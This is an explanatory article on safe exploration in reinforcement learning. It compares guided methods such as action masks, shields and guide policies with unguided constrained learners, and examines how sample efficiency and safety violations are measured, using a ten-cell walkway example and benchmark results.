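# Guided and unguided exploration in reinforcement learning: sample efficiency when unsafe states must be avoided

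## Learning by trial and error where some states must be avoided

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and observing the results, without being told which actions are correct. It receives a numerical reward after each action, and over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. This only works if the agent explores, which means trying actions whose results it can't yet predict, and some of those turn out badly. A bad result wastes a little time in a video game but does real harm in other settings. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, gives the example of robots that work around people and should never injure them, even while exploring. One response is guided exploration, in which a rule, a second policy, a human or an estimate of what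 is safe steers the agent away from danger while it learns.

In a simple example, an agent starts in the first of ten cells along a raised walkway, with a goal just past the tenth. The agent's state is its situation at any moment, which here is the cell it stands in. In every cell it has four actions: forward, wait, step off left and step off right. Forward moves it to the next cell or, from the tenth, to the goal, where it receives the only reward, which is 1. Waiting leaves it where it is. Stepping off either side makes it fall into the unsafe state, which its designer wants it to enter rarely or never. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the agent reaches the goal or falls. The agent then starts again from the first cell.

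The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means changing the policy. The return is the total reward in an episode. At each step of interaction, the agent acts and then observes the next state, the reward and any sign of danger. Each step counts as one sample. A method is sample-efficient if it needs few samples to reach a stated level of performance.

### A reward and a budget

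A designer could express danger as negative reward. But then somebody has to decide in advance how much reward a fall is worth, and a penalty that is too small leaves the dangerous behaviour profitable. The standard model keeps the two apart. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP (the usual reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book of that name), has states, actions and rewards like any other reinforcement learning problem, plus a second signal, the cost, which marks unsafe interactions, and a budget *d* for the total cost. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem in essentially this form:

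$$\max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d, \qquad J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here π is the policy, *T* is the number of steps in an episode, and *J_r* is the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards *r* averaged over the randomness in the policy and the environment. *J_c* is the same quantity with the cost *c* in place of the reward. Many papers also multiply later terms by a discount factor slightly below 1, so that distant rewards and costs count less.

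On the walkway, a fall has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0. Since a fall ends the episode, the expected cost of a policy is the probability that an episode ends in a fall, and a budget of *d* = 0.1 allows an average of one fall in ten episodes. Ray and colleagues proposed constrained problems of this kind as the main formalism for safe exploration. They also released Safety Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks that later researchers have used to test many of their own methods.

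### Three meanings of "safe"

The inequality above does not specify which policy must satisfy it. Researchers use "safe" for at least three different requirements, and readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

The weakest requirement applies the budget only to the final policy. What happens during training doesn't count, which is reasonable if training takes place in a simulator. Most algorithms guarantee no more than this. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) tabulates the theoretical guarantees of well-known methods. Of the algorithms it lists that learn by live interaction under an expected budget, only DOPE (2022) has a safety guarantee that covers training.

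Keeping within the budget throughout training is harder than meeting it only at the end. Learning produces a sequence of policies π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on, and every policy the agent runs must satisfy *J_c*(π_n) ≤ *d*. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, argue that this requirement describes the practical problem better than a condition on the end result, although they treat it as an ideal and acknowledge that users often accept some violations in exchange for more reward.

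Even then, the budget applies to the average cost, which can be low even when some episodes are bad. In the training results that *Saute RL* (2022) reports for a simulated task called Car Goal, one comparison method had a mean safety cost of 1.02. Its 90% quantile was 0 and its 99% quantile was 39, so at least 90% of the recorded costs were zero, but about 1% were 39 or more.

The strictest requirement is that the agent never enters an unsafe state, in training or afterwards. Formally, the cost must stay under its limit at every step with probability 1. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives planetary exploration and healthcare as examples of applications that need this. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) says that a budget per episode suits quantities like total energy use, but that avoiding accidents requires a constraint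 at every step.

The probability of entering an unsafe state during an episode is at most the expected number of unsafe states visited, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use in one of their proofs. A budget of 0.01 expected visits per episode therefore limits the chance of any visit to 1%. A budget of 25 doesn't limit that chance at all, because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. A budget is equivalent to the strict requirement that the agent never enter an unsafe state only if it is zero and applies to every policy the agent runs. Wachi and colleagues add that stricter constraints usually mean lower reward.

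An agent might fall off the walkway five hundred times during training and then never fall again. It would meet a budget for falls that applied only to its final policy. It would probably exceed a budget that applied throughout training, and it would certainly violate a requirement never to fall.

### Two learners without a guide

Any claim that guidance helps needs an opponent, and there are two obvious candidates.

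The unconstrained learner ignores cost and explores through randomness. The simplest method is to pick a uniformly random action with some small probability and otherwise take the action the agent currently rates best. A common alternative rewards the agent for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the available actions. The agent then maximises the sum of *r* + α*H* over time, where *r* is the reward, *H* is the policy's entropy in the current state, and a larger α keeps the behaviour more random. Random actions may not take the agent anywhere new, though. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* that a high-entropy policy may still explore little of its environment, especially where states and actions are continuous.

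At first, an unconstrained learner on the walkway is as likely to step off sideways as to go forward. It eventually learns to stay on because a fall ends the episode before any reward arrives. If a task instead gives more reward for taking a shortcut through the hazard, the same learner will learn to take it.

The constrained learner has no guide either, but its training does take the budget into account. It typically uses the Lagrangian method, which according to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) dominates safe reinforcement learning of the kind that does without a model of the environment. The idea is to fold the constraint into the objective with an adjustable price λ on cost:

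$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda \, (J_c(\pi) - d)$$

Training alternates between two adjustments. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, estimates the return and the cost, and changes the policy so as to increase the return minus λ times the cost. The algorithm then updates the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0, \; \lambda + \eta \, (J_c(\pi) - d)\right)$$

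where η is a small step size. While the cost exceeds the budget, λ rises and unsafe behaviour becomes less attractive. When the cost is under the budget, λ falls again. Apart from the floor at zero, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, spell out, λ is just its starting value plus a running sum of all past violations, scaled by the step size.

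The constrained learner takes unsafe actions early in training, mainly because it receives the cost signal only after it acts. It starts with no information about which actions are unsafe and learns this by taking them.

The penalty weight λ also takes time to grow. Suppose the budget is 25, the first policy has a cost of 60 per episode, λ starts at 0 and η is 0.01. The first update raises λ by 0.01 × (60 − 25) = 0.35. If careless behaviour earns one extra unit of reward for each unit of cost, the agent gains from it until λ reaches 1, which takes three updates at this rate. Each update needs its own batch of episodes, and the agent is far over budget in all of them. Raising η would make λ grow faster, but Stooke and colleagues note that the method's convergence proofs rely on λ changing more slowly than the policy. This implies that the agent may run many violating policies before the penalty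 takes full effect.

The cost oscillates after it first falls to the budget. By then the Lagrange multiplier λ has been accumulating violations for a long time and is at its highest, so the policy becomes too cautious. λ then falls and the cost rises again. Stooke and colleagues observed this cycle, with the cost and λ 90 degrees out of phase, and damped it by making λ respond to the current violation and its trend as well as to the accumulated sum.

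*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes instability as a widely recognised difficulty, even for methods with a single λ. Zhang and colleagues report that their recent controller cuts the rate of violations by up to 74% on standard benchmarks. But it deliberately permits early violations, using a temporary budget that starts at the untrained policy's cost and tightens gradually towards *d*. They chose this because early policies are usually far from safe, and correcting them suddenly produces cost spikes and oscillation.

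Unguided agents used as baselines in experiments on guided agents show the same weakness. Yang and colleagues trained two constrained learners from scratch on three Safety Gym navigation tasks, with ten random seeds each. One was SAC-Lagrangian, which combines the method above with an entropy bonus. The other was Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which restricts each policy update to a small neighbourhood to respect the budget, instead of slowly adjusting a penalty. On the two easier tasks, both learned safe policies but exceeded the budget early in training. On the hardest task, which placed eight hazards, a vase and the goal at new random positions in every episode, neither reached safe performance.

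### What a guide adds

A guide is any source of safety knowledge, other than the agent's own trial and error, that changes which actions the agent tries during training. Vignola and colleagues point out that nobody can certify a policy as safe without some prior assumptions about how the environment behaves. Both unguided learners can therefore stay within a budget from the first episode only by luck.

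The simplest kind of guide is a rule, such as an action mask or a shield. An action mask removes the actions its designer considers unsafe before the agent chooses; on the walkway, it would remove the two sideways steps. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes a shield as a monitor that overrides a proposed action only when that action would break a formal specification. A guide can also be a trained policy or a human who takes over from the agent when things go wrong. In one version of Yang and colleagues' method, the learner acts until it incurs its first cost in an episode, and a previously trained guide acts for the rest of the episode. A third kind of guide is an estimate of which states or policies are safe, revised as data come in. Vignola and colleagues, for example, draw several plausible models of the environment and look for policies that stay within a tightened budget in all of them.

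When a guide chooses some of the actions, the behaviour policy, which picks actions while the agent collects data, can differ from the target policy, which the agent is learning for later use. The guide can keep the behaviour policy safe even if the target policy would still enter unsafe states on its own.

An agent with such help may need fewer samples to learn its task than an agent without it, because unsafe exploration is mostly waste. A fall from the walkway loses the progress of that episode, and the tenth fall from a cell adds little to what the first one revealed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) reports experiments in which shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones every time, and in most cases learned better. But avoiding unsafe states can also increase the number of samples needed. A cautious guide also forbids some harmless actions, perhaps including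 the quickest way to the goal, and an agent that has to establish that each new step is safe before taking it gathers information slowly. Vignola and colleagues criticise earlier methods for being too conservative in this way. Yang and colleagues report that their own trained guide helps the learner solve its task faster, but they also warn that shields and safe starting policies may need a great many interactions before they arrive at an adequate policy.

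## How exploration efficiency is measured when safety counts

Whether guidance saves samples depends partly on what researchers count. Some count the steps an agent needs, others count accidents, and a few combine the two in a single number. These measures can rank the same two methods in opposite orders.

In an invented example, two methods train on the same task for 10 million steps, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. Method A's return is 0 for the first 2 million steps and 100 afterwards. Its cost per episode is 50 for the first 4 million steps and 20 afterwards. Method B's return rises linearly from 0 to 100 over the 10 million steps, and its cost is 20 throughout. Plotting return against samples gives each method a learning curve, and plotting cost the same way gives it a second curve.

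### How fast the agent learns

The most direct measure is the number of samples a method needs to reach a stated return. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) defines sample efficiency as 1/*S*, where *S* is that number. The paper compares the samples needed to reach a fixed score, rather than the scores reached with a fixed number of samples, because sample ratios are easier to interpret. A method that needs twice as many samples for the same score is half as efficient, but an agent with twice the score in a game may not play twice as well, because points can be harder to gain at some levels than at others.

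The answer still depends on which return somebody picks:

| Return to reach | Method A | Method B | Method A, within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 million steps | 1 million | 4 million |
| 50 | 2 million | 5 million | 4 million |
| 90 | 2 million | 9 million | 4 million |

Method B reaches a return of 10 twice as fast as method A, but method A reaches a return of 90 4.5 times as fast as method B. A researcher who sets the threshold after seeing the curves can therefore choose which method wins. The last column adds the condition that the policy must also stay within the budget, which method A does only after 4 million steps. Under that condition, method B reaches every return below 40 first. Runs that never reach the threshold have no *S*, so averaging over only the successful runs makes an unreliable method look better than it is.

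The area under the learning curve avoids the choice of a threshold. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks with cost budgets, call their version reward efficiency:

$$\text{reward efficiency} = \frac{1}{M} \int_{0}^{M} \frac{R(t)}{R_{\text{max}}}\, dt$$

Training lasts *M* steps, and *R*(*t*) is the return per episode after *t* steps. *R_max* is the best final return on that task among the constrained methods compared, where "final" means the average over the last 10% of the curve. Tomilin and colleagues leave the unconstrained learner out of *R_max*. On tasks where staying safe sharply reduces return, that learner gets a far higher return than the others by ignoring the budget, and dividing by its return would push all their scores towards zero.

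Method A has a return of 100 for 8 million of the 10 million steps, so its reward efficiency is 0.8. Method B averages 50 and gets 0.5. These scores depend on which methods are compared. Without method A, *R_max* would be method B's own final return, which averages 95 over the last tenth of training, and method B's score would rise to 0.53 although it learned the same way. Scores from papers that compare different sets of methods are therefore not comparable. Tomilin and colleagues write that the best method on each task ends up near 1 by construction, but that is true only of its final return. Method B finishes with as high a return as method A but scores 0.5 because it took much longer to get there.

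Very different curves can also have the same area. A method with a return of 50 in every episode would tie with method B.

### How much danger it meets on the way

The simplest safety measure is a count of how often the agent enters an unsafe state during training. It suits tasks where every entry is an accident. However, the count grows with the length of the run. It also gives a perfect score to an agent that learns nothing, such as one that always waits on the walkway and so never falls.

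Where the designer allows some cost, the measure has to take the budget into account. The second CRAX measure, cumulative violation, averages the cost above the budget over the whole of training and expresses it as a fraction of the budget:

$$\text{cumulative violation} = \frac{1}{M} \int_{0}^{M} \frac{\max\left(C(t) - d,\; 0\right)}{d}\, dt$$

Here *C*(*t*) is the cost per episode after *t* steps and *d* is the budget. Method A exceeds the budget by 25 for 4 million of its 10 million steps, so its cumulative violation is (25 × 4) / (25 × 10) = 0.4. Method B never exceeds the budget, so its cumulative violation is 0. On the two CRAX measures, method A scores 0.8 and 0.4 and method B scores 0.5 and 0, so method A learns faster but is less safe.

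Cumulative violation excludes cost below the budget, so steady costs of 1 and 24 per episode both score 0. Ray and colleagues had argued against such measures in 2019. In their view, equal amounts of cost usually mean equal risk, wherever the budget lies, so a measure should include all cost. They recommended the cost rate, which is the total cost in training divided by the number of steps. If episodes last 1,000 steps, method A has a cost rate of 0.032 and method B has a cost rate of 0.020. Multiplying by the episode length gives the average cost per training episode, 32 for method A and 20 for method B, which can be compared with the budget of 25.

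Low-cost episodes late in training can offset high-cost ones at the start when safety is measured by the cost rate. Suppose a third method has a cost of 50 for 2 million steps and 15 for the other 8 million. Its average is 22, which is within the budget, even though its cost was twice the budget for a fifth of training. Its cumulative violation is 0.2. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a very long run can average away a bad start, and that a cost that swings widely can have the same rate as a steady one. Cumulative violation does reflect such swings. A cost that alternates between 0 and 40 averages 20, like method B's, but it is 15 over the budget half the time, so its cumulative violation is 0.3.

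### One figure for both

Some researchers want a single number. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, tested a method in which a second policy takes over when the estimated risk of a violation gets too high. They compared it with its rivals by this ratio:

$$\frac{1 + \text{task successes so far}}{1 + \text{violations so far}}$$

The added ones prevent division by zero. The ratio makes sense in the tasks used by Thananjeyan and colleagues, where an episode ends as soon as the agent succeeds, for instance by lifting a block, or violates a constraint, for instance by toppling a neighbouring block. But very different records can give the same value. An agent with 9 successes and no violations scores 10, and so does an agent with 999 successes and 99 violations. An agent that has done nothing yet scores 1, as does an agent with 500 of each. Anyone whose robot could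 be damaged by a violation would want to see the two counts separately, and Thananjeyan and colleagues report them in a supplement.

The ratio of successes to violations doesn't account for the number of samples either. Thananjeyan and colleagues report that, by this ratio, their method is 2 to 20 times more efficient than the next best one in simulation, which doesn't mean that it needs 2 to 20 times fewer samples. They start counting when live training starts, so they leave out the violations they deliberately collected beforehand to teach the agent what a violation looks like. They also tuned every method to maximise the ratio, so a different metric might have led them to different settings and possibly a different ranking.

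Ray and colleagues measure return and cost separately. They rank any agent that exceeds the cost budget at the end of training below any agent that stays within it. Between two agents that stay within it after equally long training, one dominates if it is better on either final return or cost rate and at least as good on the other. Method B therefore dominates method A, since both end within the budget with a return of 100 and B has the lower cost rate. A reached that return after 2 million steps and B only after 10 million, but this doesn't affect their ranking. So a study that relies on this ranking can't show that a guide saved samples, unless training stops before the slower agent has caught up.

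### Measures used in proofs

Theoretical work often uses regret, which adds up how far the agent fell short over the whole of training. There is one regret for reward and one for cost:

$$\text{Regret}_r = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( J_r(\pi^{*}) - J_r(\pi_k) \right), \qquad \text{Regret}_c = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\left( J_c(\pi_k) - d,\; 0 \right)$$

*K* is the number of episodes, π_k is the policy the agent runs in episode *k*, and π* is the best policy that keeps within the budget. With 1,000 steps per episode, the example has 10,000 episodes. If the best safe return is 100, method A loses 100 in each of 2,000 episodes, for a reward regret of 200,000. Method B loses an average of 50 per episode over all 10,000, for a regret of 500,000. Dividing these by the best safe policy's total return, 1 million, gives 0.2 and 0.5, which are 1 minus the reward efficiencies. Reward efficiency is thus a kind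 of regret that uses the best method in the study in place of the best possible policy, which is unknown in realistic tasks. Cumulative violation is likewise the cost regret divided by the total budget. For method A, this is 100,000 / 250,000, or 0.4.

Reward regret can be misleading by itself. An agent that breaks the budget may earn more reward than π*, which makes its regret negative, so it scores better by being unsafe. Cost regret also has a weaker form that omits the maximum, so episodes under the budget offset episodes over it. In this form, method A's cost regret would fall from 100,000 to 70,000, and method B's would be −50,000. A theorem that bounds only the weaker form allows an agent to alternate between episodes far over the budget and episodes far under it.

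A proof can also show that a given number of samples is enough. A typical theorem states that after *N* samples, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's return is within ε of the best safe return and its cost is within the budget or, in some theorems, at most ε above it. The guarantee holds in every environment that fits the assumptions, including the hardest, so *N* is often far larger than a particular task needs.

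About 15,000 test episodes are enough to be 95% confident that a single fixed policy's true probability of falling on the walkway is at most 0.01 higher than the share of falls in the test. This number, ln(20) / (2 × 0.01²), comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that holds whatever the true probability is. Far fewer episodes are enough if the policy almost never falls. For example, 299 episodes without a fall put the probability below 1% with the same confidence. An algorithm with a smaller guaranteed *N* doesn't necessarily learn faster in practice. *N* also doesn't measure how many unsafe states the agent visits while it gathers those samples, unless the theorem has a separate clause about training.

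The last measure, coverage, is the share of safe states that the agent has reached. The denominator should include only states reachable without passing through an unsafe one, since a perfectly safe explorer can never visit the others. On the walkway, an agent that has got as far as the fifth of the ten cells has covered half of them. Coverage measures exploration independently of reward, but calculating it requires knowing which states are safe. In a continuous space, it also depends on how finely the space is divided into cells. Yang and colleagues avoided both problems by plotting their guides' paths and comparing them by eye.

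An agent can cover most of the safe cells without learning the task. If a safe platform of 90 cells adjoined the start of the walkway, an agent that explored the whole platform but never went past the first cell of the walkway would cover 91% of the safe cells and receive no reward. An agent that went straight to the goal would solve the task after covering only 10%.

### The head start from a guide

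Yang and colleagues define four measures for agents that start with safety knowledge from an earlier task. Each measure compares such an agent with one that learns from scratch.

- The safety jump-start is how much closer to the budget the guided agent's cost is in the first episodes. If the guided agent starts below the budget, only the unguided agent's excess counts, which here is 50 − 25 = 25.
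- The difference in time to safety is the number of extra samples that the unguided agent needs before its cost is within the budget. Here that is 4 million.
- The return jump-start is the difference in return in the first episodes. Both methods start at 0, so there is none.
- The difference in time to optimum compares the samples each agent needs to reach its best return. The guided agent takes 10 million and the unguided one 2 million, so the guide appears to cost 8 million samples.

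Yang and colleagues apply the two return measures only where both agents solve the task without violating the safety constraint. This excludes Method A and, except by luck, any other learner without a guide. Applied strictly, the return measures can therefore compare guided methods with each other, but they can't show whether a guide saves samples. To show that, a researcher has to compare a safe learner's return with an unsafe learner's and report the safety violations of both. All four measures also start counting when the guide is ready for use, so they leave out the guide's own training.

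Guided exploration has two policies to measure, the behaviour policy that acts during training and the target policy that the agent is learning. Ray and colleagues want safety regret to cover everything the agent did in training, which means measuring the behaviour policy rather than running separate tests. Yang and colleagues report return and cost for both policies, testing the target policy on its own for 100 episodes after each training epoch. A study needs both sets of results, because a competent guide can give the behaviour policy a high return from the first episode, before the learner has learned anything. Safety can also differ between the two policies. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, one method behaved safely throughout training with an expert's help but never learned a safe target policy.

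### Fast and unsafe learners in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues applied reward efficiency and cumulative violation to four methods. None of the four has a guide, so the results show how the measures behave on real training runs, but not whether guidance helps. The benchmark has eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. In one, a simple robot moves between goals among hazards; in others, a humanoid runs under a speed limit or a six-legged robot walks with some of its feet off the ground. Every run lasts 500 million steps with a safety budget of 25 per episode, and each result is the average of ten runs with different random seeds. Runs of this length are practical because the simulator works on a graphics processor and reaches around a million steps per second on some tasks. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their full evaluation took two weeks on one processor and would have taken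 nearly a year on Safety-Gymnasium, the most widely used benchmark of this kind.

The four methods include the standard Lagrangian method and a version by Stooke and colleagues that damps oscillation. The third, P3O, keeps increasing its penalty on cost by a fixed factor while the agent is over the budget. The fourth, FOCOPS, limits how far each update can move the policy while keeping the expected cost down.

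P3O had the highest mean reward efficiency, 0.59, compared with 0.51 for the standard Lagrangian method and 0.48 for the damped one. It also had the most cumulative violation on five of the eight tasks. On the humanoid task with the speed limit, its average overshoot was larger than the budget itself. No method exceeded the budget on two of the other tasks, and P3O did not have the most violation on the third, Point Circle, in which a robot orbits a fixed point inside a boundary.

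Other results from the same runs suggest that fast learning does not require violations. FOCOPS was the most efficient method on three tasks, and on all three it violated the budget less than P3O did. The damped Lagrangian method violated the budget less than the standard one on every task where either violated it, and its mean efficiency was only 0.03 lower.

The humanoid task also shows why violation figures should be reported with the return. All four methods ended within the budget, but three had exceeded it during training, which a table of final results would not show. The exception, FOCOPS, barely learned the task. Its final return was 228, while the standard Lagrangian method reached 2,443. Cost on this task comes from going too fast, which a humanoid that hardly moves forward is unlikely to do.

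Every method violated the budget noticeably on only two tasks, Point Circle and one in which the robot pushes a block to a goal. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to agents having to discover unsafe behaviour by trial. A guide could show in advance which behaviour is unsafe, so it could prevent the most violations on tasks like these.

### How many runs are enough

Because training is partly random, two runs of the same method can end with very different scores. Tomilin and colleagues trained eight methods, including one unconstrained learner, with 20 seeds on all eight tasks at the easiest level, then calculated how the 95% confidence interval around the mean final score narrows with more seeds. Its half-width was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. After that it narrowed slowly, and at ten seeds it was about 5% on the easiest tasks and still around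 30% on the hardest.

With three seeds, a mean return of 100 typically has an interval from 60 to 140. A comparison between two methods is less certain because both means are uncertain. If the means are similar and the runs are independent, the half-width for the difference is about √2 times as large, or 57% of the mean with three seeds and 31% with five. If a guide raises the final score by 25%, a study with five seeds would fail to detect the gain more than half the time. A gain of that size reported from three seeds may be due to chance.

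A narrow interval from a few seeds can also mislead. On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. It is hard to avoid using few seeds on physical robots, since each run takes time and wears the robot. Thananjeyan and colleagues used ten seeds in simulation but three on their surgical robot, where they plotted each run so that readers can see the spread. The seed study in CRAX covers final scores, not reward efficiency, so it doesn't establish how reliable the gap between 0.59 and 0.51 is.

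Running more seeds can't correct for unequal tuning. Three of the four methods in the efficiency comparison share a setting that limits how much one update can change the policy. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1, the three methods' returns on the block-pushing task rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them ahead of FOCOPS, which had led with about 50. A researcher who tunes a guided agent carefully but leaves the unguided one on default settings could find a difference that large even if the guide is useless.

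### What a fair comparison reports

A study of guided exploration should plot return and cost throughout training against the same count of samples. Readers can then calculate the number of samples needed to reach any threshold, the area under each curve, the cost rate and the amount by which cost exceeds the budget. They can also check whether methods rank the same under different measures. The cost curve should come from the behaviour policy, since that policy caused any damage during training. The study should report the target policy's return and cost separately, using tests in which the guide can't intervene.

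The study also has to state exactly what counts as a violation, how large the budget is, and whether the safety requirement applies to the final policy, to every policy in training or to every step. In the invented example, the choice of method depends on this requirement. If training takes place in a simulator and only the final policy has to be safe, method A is better because it has a good policy within the budget after 4 million steps. If the budget applies from the first episode, method A is ruled out, however fast it learns. If no unsafe state is acceptable, both methods fail, since method B also has a cost of 20 in every episode.

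Finally, readers need to know the number of seeds, how much results vary between them, and how much tuning each method received. With fewer than about five seeds, only a very large saving in samples would stand out from the noise on tasks like those in CRAX.

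## The case that guidance saves samples: rules and forbidden actions

If unsafe exploration is mostly waste, a rule that keeps the agent out of unsafe states lets it spend those samples where it can solve the task, so safety and fast learning go together. Padalkar (2026) summarizes the idea in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* as "What is known need not be learned." Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) write in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that researchers first combined the two to focus learning on relevant or safe regions and speed up convergence.

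A rule that forbids actions can save samples in several ways. The agent has fewer actions to try in each state. If failure ends an episode, its episodes last longer, so it gets further into the task before starting again. It also performs better before it has learned anything, because a random choice among safe actions usually beats a random choice among all of them. These effects differ enormously in size, and the walkway is simple enough that we can calculate them.

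### How much a mask saves on the walkway

Suppose the agent picks uniformly at random among its four actions until it first reaches the goal. It receives no reward before then, so an agent that learns from reward alone has nothing to learn from.

Waiting doesn't affect whether an attempt succeeds. Of the other three actions, one moves the agent forward and two are fatal, so the agent gets past a cell with probability 1/3 and past all ten with probability (1/3)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049. It needs an average of 59,049 episodes to succeed, and all but the last end in a fall. Half of the four actions are fatal, so the agent falls once every two steps on average, and 59,048 falls take about 118,096 steps.

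An action mask that removes the two sideways steps leaves forward and wait. The agent then moves forward on half its steps, on average, and reaches the goal in an average of 20 steps without falling. This is almost 6,000 times as fast as the random agent, and the gap grows with the length of the walkway. With *n* cells, the random agent needs an average of 2(3ⁿ − 1) steps and the masked agent needs 2*n*. For twenty cells, that is nearly 7 billion steps compared with 40.

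Now suppose that a fall still has a cost of 1 but leaves the agent in its cell. One step in four goes forward, so the agent crosses the ten cells in 40 steps and falls 20 times on the way. With the mask, it still takes 20 steps. Halving the number of actions therefore halves the number of samples. The mask saved more in the original version only because each fall sent the agent back to the start.

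An obvious objection is that no sensible learner would fall 59,048 times. The walkway has only 20 fatal actions, two in each cell. An agent that otherwise acts at random but never repeats a fatal action in the same cell falls at most 20 times, and on average reaches the goal after about 18 falls and 184 steps. If the agent also generalises, so that one fall on either side teaches it never to step that way in any cell, it falls about twice and needs about 25 steps.

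| Agent | Steps to first success | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| Random, a fall ends the episode | 118,096 | 59,048 |
| Never repeats a fatal action in the same cell | about 184 | about 18 |
| Generalises from one fall on each side | about 25 | about 2 |
| Random, a fall only has a cost | 40 | 20 |
| Random, sideways steps masked | 20 | 0 |

The mask therefore has a huge advantage only when failures end the episode and the learner learns very little from each one. It saves half of the samples if failures don't end the episode, and about five steps if the learner generalises well. In the second case it still prevents two falls, which may matter a great deal to the robot's owner, but this improves safety and barely improves sample efficiency.

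### From a rule to a mask

On the walkway, a designer can write down which actions to forbid. This is harder when an action does no immediate harm but makes harm unavoidable later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* gives the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An agent opens and closes the inflow valve, and must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. While the valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in per second, and there may be no outflow. Opening the valve can therefore add 6 litres before the agent may close it again, so the mask must forbid opening it when the level is above 93 litres.

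A program can work out such limits by treating the environment as an opponent in a game. It starts with all the states that satisfy the rule and repeatedly deletes any state in which every action might lead outside the remaining set, until no such states are left. In the states that remain, the agent can stay safe whatever the environment does, and the mask permits exactly the actions whose possible results all lie in this set. For the tank, the game had 602 states and the computation took less than a second.

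The program needs a model of only the parts of the environment that affect safety. In the tank example, the agent's task is to save energy, and the heater's consumption depends on the water level in some unknown way, but the mask works without this information. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) showed that a shield can do without probabilities as well. Its agents can't observe their exact state, so the shield tracks every state the agent might be in, using only a list of which transitions are possible. It permits an action only if the agent could still be certain of avoiding danger afterwards.

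If every action carries some danger, a strict mask would forbid everything. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, instead calculate the risk of each action:

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s')$$

Here *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and *p*_min(*s′*) is the lowest achievable probability of ever entering an unsafe state from *s′*. The mask keeps the actions whose risk is at most a threshold δ. If no action qualifies, it keeps the least risky ones.

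The threshold applies to single actions, so the risk over a whole episode can be much higher. Suppose the walkway is slippery and each step forward has a 2% chance of a fall. Waiting is safe, so *p*_min is 0 in every cell, and the risk of going forward is 0.02. A threshold of 0.05 permits each step, but the agent has to take ten of them, and its chance of falling along the way is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A threshold of 0.01 would forbid going forward, and the agent would never reach the goal.

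### What the learner sees when a guide steps in

A mask rules out unsafe actions before the agent chooses. A guide can also let the agent choose freely and then correct an unsafe choice, either by replacing it with a safe action or by projecting it, which means executing the closest safe action. Krasowski and colleagues use these three categories (masking, replacement and projection) to classify methods that guarantee safety throughout training.

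The choice affects how the agent explores. Suppose that in some cell of the walkway the agent's policy gives forward a probability of 0.3, wait 0.1, left 0.4 and right 0.2. The guide doesn't permit the last two, so their combined probability of 0.6 has to go elsewhere:

| Guide | Forward | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Replacement with a random safe action | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Replacement with a fixed safe action, wait | 0.3 | 0.7 |

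The mask preserves the policy's three-to-one preference for forward over wait. Random replacement weakens this preference, so the agent explores more. Replacement with a fixed action makes the agent wait most of the time. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, so it suits continuous actions such as steering angles. If the safe range is from −10 to 10 degrees and the agent proposes 40, the guide steers at 10. Every proposal outside the range becomes 10 or −10, so the agent tries the edges of the range far more often than the middle.

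Replacement and projection also require a choice about what the learner records. Suppose the agent proposes to step left and the guide makes it wait. One option is to record the proposed action with the actual result. Stepping left then looks harmless in the data, because the agent stayed in its cell. This causes no problems while the guide remains in place, but the policy may be useless without it. A second option is to add a penalty to the reward whenever the guide intervenes. The third is to record that the agent waited, which is accurate but isn't what its policy chose. Off-policy algorithms can learn from such data, but on-policy algorithms, such as the widely used PPO, assume that their data come from the current policy, and violating that assumption can spoil the update. Masking avoids the problem because the agent always executes the action it chose, but it requires an algorithm that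 accepts masks.

Krasowski and colleagues compared all three kinds of guide with unguided learners on two control tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane. They used five standard algorithms and ten seeds for each. All the guided agents stayed safe throughout, while the unguided ones still had some violations after they had converged. On the quadrotor, random replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking. With a penalty for interventions, replacement and projection did better than the average unguided learner.

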